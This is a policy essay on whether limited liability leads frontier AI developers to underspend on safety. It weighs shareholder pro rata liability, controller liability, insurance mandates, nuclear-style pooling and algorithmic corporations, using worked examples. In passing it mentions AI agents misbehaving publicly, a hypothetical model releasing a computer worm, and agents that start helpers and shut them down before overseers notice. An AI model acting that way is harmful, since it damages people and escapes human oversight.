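Anthropic blamed its competitors in February 2026 when it withdrew a promise to stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. It said that if only some companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it made little sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

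A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own choices, so better evidence comes from comparing what Anthropic does alone with what it would accept if every developer had to do the same. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Rojas reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait at least 60 days. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures, including how it allocates computing power, to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

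Competition can also improve safety. Amodei tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Good practices spread this way only if recruits can see them, and recruits may never learn that a company privately decided to skip a month of testing.

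### Safety research that rivals can copy

A developer pays the whole cost of a safety discovery, but every other developer can use it once it becomes public. Suppose a $1 billion research program would save each of five developers $400 million in expected damages. The program would save the industry $2 billion, but no developer would pay for it alone. This would be true even if each developer could pay for all the harm it might cause, so abolishing limited liability would not solve the problem.

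Trout thinks this matters most for basic research, such as looking for entirely new ways to build provably safe AI systems. Developers have more reason to pay for small improvements to existing training methods, because those also make their products better.

It is less clear that copying lowers the share of the research budget spent on safety. Rivals also copy methods for making models more capable, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. A developer that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret makes the safety research easier to copy, but it may publish because it wants others to use the work.

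Companies can also share the cost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body could stop one developer from taking fewer precautions than the others, but it might not pay for research.

### Failing before the accident happens

A start-up can fail because it causes a disaster or because it runs out of money, and its owners lose the company either way. In 2017, Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled how much care owners take when they face both risks, and Trout applies their results to AI. If an accident is the greater threat to the company's survival, its owners may take more care than they should. If running out of money is the greater threat, they take less care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on care makes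 that failure more likely.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion to its owners, and spending an extra $100 million on safety would cut the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $200 million to the owners, so they would normally spend the money. But if the company is so short of cash that the spending also raises its chance of running out of money by 0.2 points, it costs them another $200 million on average, and they don't spend it.

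Studies of airlines and workplace injuries found that safety was worse at companies with low profits, which fits this account but has other possible explanations. Among AI developers, the fear of failing first has probably weakened since Trout wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised so much money. It could return quickly if their revenue stopped growing, because they have promised to spend far more money than they have.

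### Overconfident founders and government rescue

Technology founders tend to be optimists, and venture capital funds prefer to back founders with very ambitious plans. Trout adds that the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Experience corrects such mistakes when accidents are frequent, but it may correct them too late when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

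This problem would remain even if every developer wanted to act responsibly. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If they decide independently, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will release such a model.

The leaders of these companies talk openly about the danger. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If founders are overconfident, they may mostly be overestimating their own ability to prevent the disaster. A larger possible penalty has little effect on someone who is sure the accident will happen at another company.

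Owners may also expect the government to rescue their company. This would make them less careful only if the disaster were large enough for the government to step in and the company were too important to let fail. Trout thinks AI developers increasingly meet the second condition, because recent administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to national security. But he notes that a disaster might bring harsh regulation instead, and that the government gave BP little help after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

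A government rescue could weaken the owners' reason to prevent a disaster if it kept the company alive with loans or contracts, because the owners could then keep some of their wealth. Their reason would be as strong as before if the government compensated the victims and let the shareholders lose everything. In the worked example of a $1 trillion disaster, owners with $1.7 trillion at stake and a 50 percent chance of a complete rescue would want $2.1 billion of safety spending instead of $2.8 billion.

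### How capped losses make the other causes worse

*Overcoming Judgment-Proofness* (Gabriel Weil) and *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) treat developers' inability to pay damages as a central problem and propose remedies. The best argument for this view is that a race between developers is more dangerous when they can't lose much.

In the earlier choice between a faster and a slower plan, the owners would choose the slower one only if they stood to lose more than about $8 trillion in a $50 trillion disaster. If waiting meant that a rival reached the market first, cutting the slower plan's prize from $1.5 trillion to $0.5 trillion, the owners would wait only if they stood to lose more than about $29 trillion.

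Despite the rival, owners who had to pay for the whole $50 trillion would choose the slower plan. Owners with $200 billion at stake prefer the faster plan even without a race. In this example, then, the reckless decision results from the limit on the owners' losses, whether or not there is a race. This supports Weil and Friedman, as long as the developer judges the risk correctly.

The worked example of safety spending roughly compares the effects of capped losses and overconfidence. If either the owners' possible loss or the developer's estimate of the risk is ten times too small, the developer spends $2.3 billion less than it should, or nothing at all. The table shows the shortfall from capped losses alone.

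| Harm from the disaster | Shortfall if owners lose $1.7 trillion | Shortfall if owners lose $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | none | none |
| $1 trillion | none | $1.6 billion |
| $13.7 trillion (a million deaths) | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $50 trillion | $3.4 billion | $5.5 billion |

If a $1 trillion disaster would wipe out a $1.7 trillion company, capped losses don't reduce the company's safety spending, so any underspending must have another cause. For a $50 trillion disaster, capped losses reduce spending more than a tenfold underestimate of the risk would. Trout could therefore be right about most accidents, and Weil and Friedman about the worst ones.

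Limited liability accounts for only part of these shortfalls, because shareholders' other wealth is also limited. If Anthropic's shareholders could together pay another $5 trillion and could influence the safety budget, removing limited liability would close about $1.4 billion of the $2.1 billion shortfall for a disaster costing $13.7 trillion.

### Is a trillion dollars of equity enough?

One argument that limited liability matters little is that owners with a trillion dollars at risk have every reason to be careful. The table supports this for disasters that cost up to about a trillion dollars, if they would destroy the company and could be traced to it. The argument is strongest for precautions with a fixed cost, such as hiring a hundred more safety researchers, because the loss they help prevent rises with the company's value while their salaries don't.

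It works much less well when care means waiting. Suppose a delay would cost a developer 1 percent of its value, and a disaster would destroy the company. The owners gain from the delay only if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least one percentage point. That threshold is the same for a company worth $60 billion and one worth $1.7 trillion, because the more valuable company would lose more from both the delay and the disaster.

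A delay could benefit the public even if it reduced the risk by much less than the owners would require. For a company worth $1.7 trillion, the delay would cost $17 billion. If the disaster would cost $13.7 trillion, the delay is worthwhile for the public once it cuts the risk by about an eighth of a percentage point, leaving aside what users lose by waiting. The owners would reject any delay that cut the risk by between an eighth of a point and a full point.

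A large equity stake should therefore make developers willing to spend on safety staff but reluctant to slow down. Anthropic's recent conduct fits the first prediction better than the second, since it also chose to delay a training run. Its managers may care about more than the share price, or they may think the delay reduces risk enough to benefit even shareholders.

### Have developers become more careful as they got richer?

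If capped losses were the main cause of underspending, developers should have become more careful as their owners had more to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in early 2025, and its value has grown more than twentyfold since then. In the worked example of a $1 trillion disaster, owners with $60 billion at stake would spend nothing on safety, while owners with $1.7 trillion at stake would spend $2.8 billion.

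Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026, during this rise, it withdrew its promise to pause. In November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, it announced the delayed training run and the move of more than 100 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the pauses, although Alphabet and Microsoft can pay far more in damages. That might count against the theory, or it might only mean that Alphabet's and Microsoft's models had caused fewer alarming incidents.

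This is not a good test because too much else changed at the same time. The models became more capable, so the possible harm grew along with the developers' wealth. AI agents misbehaved publicly, and Congress began to consider stricter laws. The survival explanation also predicts that richer companies will take more care, because they have less fear of failing first. Even a clear rise in safety spending would therefore not show which explanation was right.

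There is also no consistent record of spending. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent covers one week, and without earlier figures nobody can tell whether the share has risen or fallen. The amount of computing power used for safety may have grown greatly while its share stayed the same. Researchers would need annual figures for safety staff, money and computing power from every leading developer, using the same definitions, along with a record of delayed releases. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators monitor its figures would be a start.

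Researchers would also need events that changed how much a developer's owners could lose without changing its models. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 comes close, because it made xAI part of a company with far more to lose. If xAI became more careful relative to other developers soon afterward, that would suggest that capped losses had limited its precautions. But the purchase also gave xAI access to more money, so the improvement could instead reflect less fear of running out. A change in liability law that affected some developers without changing their finances would be a cleaner test. Even then, researchers would have only a handful of frontier developers to compare, while the study of Texas oil wells had thousands of firms.

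## Would it work to make shareholders or controllers pay?

If a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, the most direct remedy is to make its owners pay the rest. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman worked out how a court could do this when a company has thousands of shareholders. Under their rule, pro rata shareholder liability, each shareholder would owe a share of the uncovered loss equal to their share of the company. The rule would cover only torts, so lenders would still have no claim on shareholders.

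In the earlier example, a developer with $200 billion of assets causes $1 trillion of harm and leaves $800 billion uncovered. A shareholder with 1 percent would owe $8 billion, and a pension fund with 0.01 percent would owe $80 million. Both would also lose their shares. No shareholder would have to cover what another couldn't pay, so if the holders of 30 percent had no money, victims would be left $240 billion short.

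Ordinary partners face a harsher rule, joint and several liability, which lets victims collect everything from whichever partner can pay. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a hotel company in which a rich investor owns 5 percent and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million under the pro rata rule and $200 million under the partners' rule. Victims would prefer the partners' rule, but shareholders would again have to watch each other's wealth.

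Hansmann and Kraakman would also pay lenders before victims, because victims could still claim against shareholders. Victims would then depend on how much could be collected from shareholders. In the earlier example with $100 billion of loans and bonds, victims now get about 14 cents on the dollar from the company. If all lenders were paid first, victims would get 10 cents from the company, and shareholders would owe them $900 billion. Victims would get more than they do now as long as shareholders paid at least 5 percent of that.

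### Which day's shareholders owe the money

Shares change hands constantly, so the rule must specify the date that determines which shareholders pay. If it charged whoever held shares when the court gave judgment, shareholders would have years to sell them, or give them away, to people with no assets to seize. If it charged whoever held them when the harm occurred, the rule would be unmanageable for slow harms. Asbestos, for example, injured people over decades, and a court would have to trace everyone who owned shares in that time.

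Hansmann and Kraakman propose an "information-based" date for deciding which shareholders are liable. Liability would fall on whoever holds shares when victims file claims, when managers realize that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever comes first. Suppose a model releases a computer worm on Monday, the executives understand on Wednesday that lawsuits will follow, and the first victim sues in May. Wednesday's shareholders would be liable, and someone who buys shares on Thursday would owe nothing for this disaster, so trading could continue. If the company announced too late a date, a court could set an earlier one.

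This means an employee who helped to release a flawed model and sold their shares before it failed would owe nothing, and the buyer would owe the employee's part. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this gap because the alternative would expose anyone who had ever owned a share to claims for life.

The new shareholders would also control a company whose old shareholders owed the damages, so they could reject a good settlement at no cost to themselves. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest buying insurance after the event, as the owners of the MGM hotel in Las Vegas did after a fire, but they concede that this works only if the expected damages would not bankrupt the company. After a $1 trillion disaster, the old shareholders would need their own committee to negotiate for them.

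### How share prices would carry the risk

Few shareholders talk to a company's managers, so the rule would influence managers mainly through the share price. In the earlier model of safety spending, the $200 billion developer spent $0.69 billion and left a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. Under the rule, its shareholders would face an expected bill of 0.5 percent of $800 billion, or $4 billion, and informed investors would pay $4 billion less for the company.

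Suppose the managers spend another $1.6 billion and cut the risk to 0.1 percent. Under limited liability, this saves shareholders only $0.8 billion in expected losses, so the company's value falls by $0.8 billion. Under the pro rata rule, it saves them $4 billion, so the company's value rises by $2.4 billion and managers who care about the share price would spend the money.

That depends on investors having some idea of the risk and on managers noticing the effect. For a company worth $1.7 trillion, a $4 billion discount is about a quarter of a percent. Anthropic's value moved by far more than that during its first day of trading. A manager could easily miss the discount, although one with a large personal stake might calculate it. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the rule would help even if managers ignored it, because dangerous companies would find it harder to raise money and fewer of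 them would exist.

Making shareholders liable would also raise settlements. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a firm that does $150 million of damage but has only $10 million of assets and $50 million of insurance. Victims with a two-thirds chance of winning expect $40 million from a trial, so they would accept a settlement of $45 million. If rich shareholders were liable for the rest, the victims would refuse anything below $100 million. Limited liability therefore lowers what companies pay even in cases that never reach bankruptcy.

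A newer proposal, Valaquenta's *Of Equitable Liability*, would have shareholders who want limited liability buy it from regulated underwriters, as a certificate they must renew. In the example, a fair price for covering all the shares would be $4 billion plus the underwriters' costs. But the underwriters would need $800 billion after a disaster, which is more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers.

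### Collecting from millions of people

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that collecting from the shareholders of a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman think collection would be more like chasing unpaid invoices, which bankruptcy trustees already do for companies with thousands of customers. The victims would already have proved their case against the company, so a shareholder could dispute only whether they held the shares on the relevant date. Anyone who disputed this and lost would pay the cost of collection. A trustee could sell the smallest debts to a collection agency or ignore them, since most of the money would come from large holders.

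How much small savers would owe depends heavily on the size of the disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman assume that damages would rarely exceed a public company's value by more than five times. At that limit, someone with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. They compare this risk to driving, which few people avoid even though it exposes them to unlimited damages.

If a saver has $100,000 in an index fund, with 2 percent of it in a developer worth $1.7 trillion, the saver's part of an $800 billion shortfall would be about $940. If the disaster killed a million people and cost $13.7 trillion, that part would be almost $16,000. The fund would pay by selling other shares, probably while the whole market was falling.

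Such a bill would not help the saver's fund judge AI risks better. For the largest disasters, pro rata liability would act more as compulsory insurance than as a deterrent, with all shareholders helping to pay the victims. That could still be fairer than leaving the loss with whoever was in the hospital when the worm struck.

### Shares that move out of reach

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, predicted that financial markets would defeat the proposed rule even if it were desirable, as Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) explain in their reply, *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* At a 0.5 percent risk, a 1 percent stake in the developer carries an expected liability of $40 million for an investor whom courts can reach. An investor beyond the courts' reach has no such liability, so they can pay up to $40 million more for the same shares. Such investors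 would gradually buy the dangerous companies.

The developer could also sell securities that behave like shares but have another name, such as convertible notes. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that courts could treat these as shares when a company uses them to escape liability. Replacing shares with ordinary debt wouldn't help the owners much either, because the same liability would fall on fewer shares.

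Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic show how hard it would be to separate shareholders from lenders. If $800 billion of liability were left uncovered, Amazon would owe $117 billion if courts counted only its shares and up to $189 billion if they counted the notes too. But Amazon bought the notes when shareholders had limited liability, so it was not trying to avoid liability, and a court would probably treat the notes as debt. Later investors could copy the arrangement and cite Amazon as proof that it was normal.

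Hansmann and Kraakman regard foreign shareholders as the hardest case, because a foreign court may refuse to make them pay. They suggest that in risky industries at least 60 percent of shares should belong to American residents, to institutions with large American assets, or to investors from countries that accept the judgments of American courts, though they admit that the figure is arbitrary. The remaining shareholders could then owe the foreigners' part as well. If 30 percent of the developer's shares belonged to investors who could not be made to pay, the holder of 1 percent would owe $11.4 billion instead of $8 billion. American investors would therefore have good reason to check who else was buying shares. State-owned funds from the Gulf and Singapore have invested in frontier developers, so the limit would affect how these companies raise money.

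People go to great lengths to escape liability. In 1990, with tougher oil-spill laws coming, a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell everything he had in the United States and move his family to Switzerland. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many people have enough money to buy a dangerous business but so little to lose outside it. They are probably right about companies that train frontier models. But a start-up that runs AI agents on someone else's model needs far less money, and its founders may own little besides their shares.

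### Courts and distant shareholders

Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 1992 that a single state could not adopt the rule on its own. *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman 1992) describes her argument and responds to it. Suppose Illinois made shareholders liable, and a Delaware company with a shareholder in Massachusetts poisoned a town in Illinois. Alexander argued that the law of the state of incorporation decides what shareholders owe, so Delaware could protect them. She also argued that the Constitution forbids Illinois courts to demand money from someone in Massachusetts who owns shares but controls nothing.

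Hansmann and Kraakman answer with the example of a widower in Massachusetts who puts his life savings into an oil company. If a judgment from an Illinois court over an oil spill bankrupts the company, he loses his savings, and nobody thinks this violates his rights. They see no reason why the court's power should stop at the amount he invested. He also wouldn't have to travel to Illinois to defend himself, because the company would already have fought the case.

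They also have precedent. California's old shareholder liability law applied to outside companies that did business there, and in 1901 and 1914 the Supreme Court let the state enforce it against shareholders elsewhere. The 1914 case, *Thomas v. Matthiessen*, involved an Arizona company whose charter exempted shareholders from liability. But Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the law on this point is unsettled.

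Both sides agreed that a federal law would be better, and Alexander described one she thought would be constitutional. Her objection is therefore more about who could adopt the rule than about whether it could work. That matters for AI because Illinois has passed a law on frontier developers and Congress has not.

### California and American Express

California industrialized under a pro rata rule of unlimited shareholder liability, which lasted about eighty years, until 1931. The rule covered a company's ordinary debts as well as its torts, a heavier burden than Hansmann and Kraakman propose. This history is evidence against the common criticism that nobody would trade shares that came with unlimited liability.

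American Express is a closer test because it was a large national company. It began as a delivery business, and *Determinants of share price movements in emerging equity markets* explains that it was an unincorporated company under New York law. It could sell shares to the public, but shareholders had unlimited pro rata liability. The directors accepted this because the law gave unincorporated delivery firms other advantages. The shares traded throughout the 1950s, and *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability* (Grossman 1995) studies them in that period. According to *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008), American Express was apparently the last publicly traded US company with unlimited liability.

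American Express then came close to needing its shareholders' money. In 1963, a customer of one of its warehouse subsidiaries was found to have borrowed against salad oil in tanks that held mostly water. *Don't Leave Home Without It* reports that the claims exceeded the market value of all American Express shares, but the company settled them at a cost of $32 million after tax, without billing its shareholders. In 1965, it became an ordinary corporation with limited liability.

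These cases show that such shares can trade, but they are weaker evidence that the rule would last. Shareholders tolerated unlimited liability at American Express while it cost them nothing, and the company gave it up within two years of the first serious scare. Double liability for bank shareholders ended similarly, after shareholders had to pay. Investors in an AI developer would have read its warnings about catastrophic harm, so they might demand a larger discount from the start.

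### Charging the people in control

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of Florida, would make whoever controls the company pay, not ordinary shareholders. LoPucki calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" and lists AI first among the technologies that could make limited liability more destructive. LoPucki's article cites an estimate by Michael Simkovic that businesses shifted $4.3 trillion of risks and losses onto other people in 2017. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it is roughly twice the profits of all American corporations that year, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

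Nina Mendelson suggested in 2002 that controlling shareholders should have unlimited liability. LoPucki would instead hold people liable for actually controlling the company, not merely for being able to, and would include controllers who own no shares. Whoever was in control when the company did wrong would be liable, even if the harm came later. A founder who approved a reckless release in June and sold out in July would still be liable for the disaster in August. This rule would cover people who sell early, whom the pro rata rule misses, and victims could usually collect through one lawsuit.

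Foreign controllers would have to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld a similar condition in 2023, when it let Pennsylvania treat a company's registration there as consent to being sued in its courts. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the country. That would be a serious threat to a foreign developer with many American customers, but it would have little effect on one that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in the United States.

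The rule would help victims most when a rich company controls a poor one. In the earlier example of a $20 billion subsidiary whose parent was as rich as Alphabet, victims collected 7 cents on the dollar. With the parent liable as controller, they could collect in full. The pro rata rule would give the same result, because the parent owns all the shares.

At Anthropic the rule would raise very little money, because the founders' wealth is mainly in shares that a disaster would make worthless. A court might decide that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are controllers too. Few people would accept a position that gave them no share in the profits but could leave them owing $800 billion. Unless Congress exempted the trustees, the rule could drive away the people Anthropic appointed to resist pressure for profit.

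Like the *Bestfoods* ruling, a test of actual control gives owners a reason to stay out of safety decisions. Mendelson's version avoids this because an owner with the power to intervene would be liable whether or not they used it.

Hansmann and Kraakman had already objected to any rule that makes only some shareholders liable. If only parents with 100 percent of a subsidiary had to pay, they would sell 5 percent. If the threshold were 50 percent, parents would keep 49 percent and still run the company. LoPucki's test is harder to escape because it depends on who really makes the decisions, but lawyers would argue over who that is. Stefan Lo's narrower proposal, in *Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company's Torts* (2025), would make controlling shareholders liable only for injuries and deaths. The families of patients killed by the worm could use such a law, but hospitals could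 not use it to recover the cost of ruined equipment.

### Unlimited liability after the fact

An essay posted online in September 2026 proposed something much cruder for AI. If a company had behaved badly enough, the legislature could declare it an "unlimited liability corporation". Victims could then take everything its executives owned, and perhaps pursue employees, lawyers and shareholders. The essay also speculated about much harsher punishments. Its author did not want anyone to pass such a law now, but hoped that imagining it would make executives more careful.

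Under LoPucki's rule, everyone would know beforehand who must pay, and a court would decide whether the company had done wrong. The essay's version would single out one company afterwards. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, so this version would almost certainly fail in court. A general law might survive even if it applied to past conduct. The federal Superfund law, for example, made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before it passed.

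The threat is also a poor deterrent. To be deterred, an executive would have to believe that the disaster would happen, that the government would survive it and that legislators would then change the law. To an executive who believed the disaster would happen, the rest would hardly matter. But the essay is right that limited liability exists because legislatures granted it, and that an angry public could take it away.

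### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which AI agents would run. An A-corp would own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Identifiable people would own it, but an AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate that authorized its actions. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Otherwise the A-corp's own money would be at stake, which is close to ordinary limited liability.

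Their reason is that people will not supervise everything their agents do. One agent may start dozens of others, use models from several companies and shut its helpers down before anyone notices a problem. Punishing an owner who knew nothing may not change what the agents do next. But an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it would have reason to avoid damages that used them up. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources, and they expect this to give courts a stable company to hold liable.

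LoPucki wants to hold a person liable rather than the company, while Arbel and colleagues want the company itself to bear the loss. An A-corp would show which agent acted and for whom, which LoPucki's rule does not do, and nobody can hold a controller liable without knowing that. But it also recreates the problem of companies that can't pay, because an owner could set up a thousand A-corps with small balances, much as the New York taxi owner divided his cabs among separate companies.

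Making the owners pay the shortfall would give them a reason to fund each A-corp properly or buy insurance. It might also discourage people from registering their agents, and then victims would not know whom to sue. The case for protecting owners is strongest for small accidents, where the A-corp can pay and a clear defendant matters most. For an agent that could shut down a power grid, holding the owner liable seems more important than encouraging registration.

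### How each owner would respond

The table shows what owners of a company like Anthropic would owe for an $800 billion shortfall. The stakes of the venture fund and the index fund are invented.

| Owner | Share of the company | Owed if all shareholders pay | Owed if only controllers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder | 1.4% | $11 billion | up to $800 billion |
| A venture fund | 1% | $8 billion | nothing, unless it runs the company |
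| Amazon | 14.6% | $117 billion | probably nothing |
| Google | 13.4% | $107 billion | probably nothing |
| An index fund | 0.1% | $800 million | nothing |

Neither rule would deter a founder whose whole fortune is in the company, because a disaster would wipe out that fortune anyway. A founder who had sold $5 billion of shares and bought other investments would have much more to lose. The pro rata rule might therefore discourage founders from selling, or make them more careful once they had. It would also complicate Anthropic's pledges, because a charity that kept the founders' donated shares would take on the liability that comes with them, so it would probably sell them quickly.

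A venture fund that paid $100 million for its 1 percent can now lose only that amount, but under pro rata liability it would owe 80 times as much. One disaster could wipe out the gains from every other company it had backed. The fund would want strong evidence of safety before investing, or it would stay away. That would slow dangerous and harmless developers alike unless investors could tell them apart. Controller liability would not change the fund's willingness to gamble.

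An index fund could easily pay $800 million but could do little to prevent the disaster. It has to hold whatever is in the index, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote it.

Amazon and Google are the most useful shareholders to charge if the aim is both to pay victims and to prevent the harm. Together they would owe $224 billion, more than the developer in the example owns, and that alone would raise victims' recovery from 20 cents on the dollar to 42. They also supply the computers, so they could insist on seeing safety tests before providing more. LoPucki's rule probably wouldn't apply to them, because their shares carry almost no votes. The pro rata rule would apply only while they remained shareholders, so both could escape it by selling their shares and still earn money from Anthropic through cloud contracts.

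## Can developers be made to face the full loss while limited liability stays?

Lawmakers could keep shareholders' limited liability and still change how much a developer, its rivals or its managers stand to lose. They could require developers to hold minimum assets or insurance, make the whole industry pay for one company's disaster, charge developers for catastrophes they risked but did not cause, or hold back managers' pay.

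### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could bar any company with less than, say, $200 billion of assets from training frontier models. In Shavell's 2005 model, such a rule improves safety by excluding the parties with the fewest assets, who would take the least care and have the least reason to avoid a dangerous business. It doesn't make those who qualify more careful, because each party's assets are fixed in the model.

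The rule also excludes some firms that should operate. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $100 billion spends nothing on safety, creates $10 billion of expected harm, and expects to pay only $1 billion of it. A ban helps if the developer's model is worth $3 billion, because the developer would otherwise build it and society would lose $7 billion on average. But if the model is worth $15 billion, society would still gain $5 billion on average, and a ban would prevent that gain.

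Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone who can pay almost the full amount already makes nearly the right choices, so shutting them out prevents very little harm and sometimes blocks a worthwhile project. But Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its likelihood, the best policy can be to ban everyone who couldn't pay in full. The emergency shutdown system that the developer had no reason to buy in the earlier example is this kind of care.

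Real companies can raise more capital, and Shavell expects that this would justify a higher minimum asset requirement. In the example, a developer that increased its assets from $200 billion to $500 billion would raise its safety spending from $0.69 billion to $1.61 billion. But it would have to hold the added money rather than spend it, and Anthropic needs its cash to pay for computing power.

Insurance lets a company meet a requirement without owning the whole amount. Suppose the law requires $500 billion in assets and insurance combined, and the $200 billion developer buys insurance for the other $300 billion. If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and set the premium accordingly, the developer spends $1.61 billion on care, as much as it would if it owned all $500 billion. The premium is about $600 million. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance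 requirement is always better than the best asset requirement.

When insurers can't observe how careful a developer is, insurance can lead it to spend less on safety. The reduction is small for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer with or without cover. The premium of about $1.5 billion leaves it with slightly less to lose, so it cuts safety spending by less than $8 million. The reduction is much larger for an accident the developer could have paid for itself. Without insurance, a developer facing a possible $150 billion accident would spend about $400 million on safety. With $100 billion of cover, it has only $50 billion at stake and spends nothing.

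Insurers can help prevent losses as well as pay for them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect power plants, and expects AI insurers to model risks, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. A premium also turns a remote loss into a bill that an overconfident founder has to pay now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes a narrow mandate, under which a few major developers would insure only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive leaves the risk with the developer. This is a good plan for getting an informed outsider into the labs, although the insurer could pay for only a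 small part of the worst losses.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Even $20 billion of cover would raise victims' recovery after a $1 trillion disaster only from 20 cents on the dollar to 22. Weil suggests that regulators estimate the worst harm a model could do and let the developer release it only with insurance for that amount. No insurer could sell a policy for a model that could do $1 trillion of harm, so the requirement would amount to a ban. A ban may be right for some models, but the regulator's estimate of the harm, rather than the insurance, would then determine whether the model is released.

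### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

The owners of American nuclear plants already insure each other. Congress set up their liability system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when most people involved believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The money for one accident would come from these sources, according to Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

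| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| A possible 5 percent surcharge on those payments | about $0.8 billion |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and one closed reactor in California that still takes part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counted 94 licensed reactors in August. The private insurance is cheap, at about $1.5 million a year for an average site. The owners pay the rest only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of the worst accident would wait more than six years for all the money.

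After a severe radioactive release, the owners must give up most of their legal defenses. In return, they owe nothing beyond the $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to help with the rest. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

No American nuclear accident has come near these limits. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. Insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Families sent back several thousand dollars.

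In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects that a cap like this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Trout replies that every company's liability is already capped at its assets, so a legal cap well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. Trout also doubted in 2024 that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Anthropic alone now has about that much cash, so a $200 billion cap would no longer increase what it could lose.

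Owners owe the same amount for each reactor however safe it is, so the shared payments do not reward care, but they could still give owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes how the institute once forced out two top executives of a utility by taking its ignored warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator.

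The shared payments probably had little to do with this success. Congress added them in 1975, four years before the institute existed, and at the time operators owed at most $5 million per reactor. The reasons Trout gives include peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation.

### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a more demanding pool. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of the damage, all the other frontier developers pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

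Suppose Anthropic caused a $1 trillion disaster and paid its $200 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together have about $1 trillion of net assets, and OpenAI and SpaceX recently raised a combined $200 billion or so. These five companies could cover the other $800 billion with about two-thirds of that total, but they would have to find the money while investors were pulling out of AI companies. If the disaster killed a million people and cost $13.7 trillion, everything the six companies had would cover about a tenth of it.

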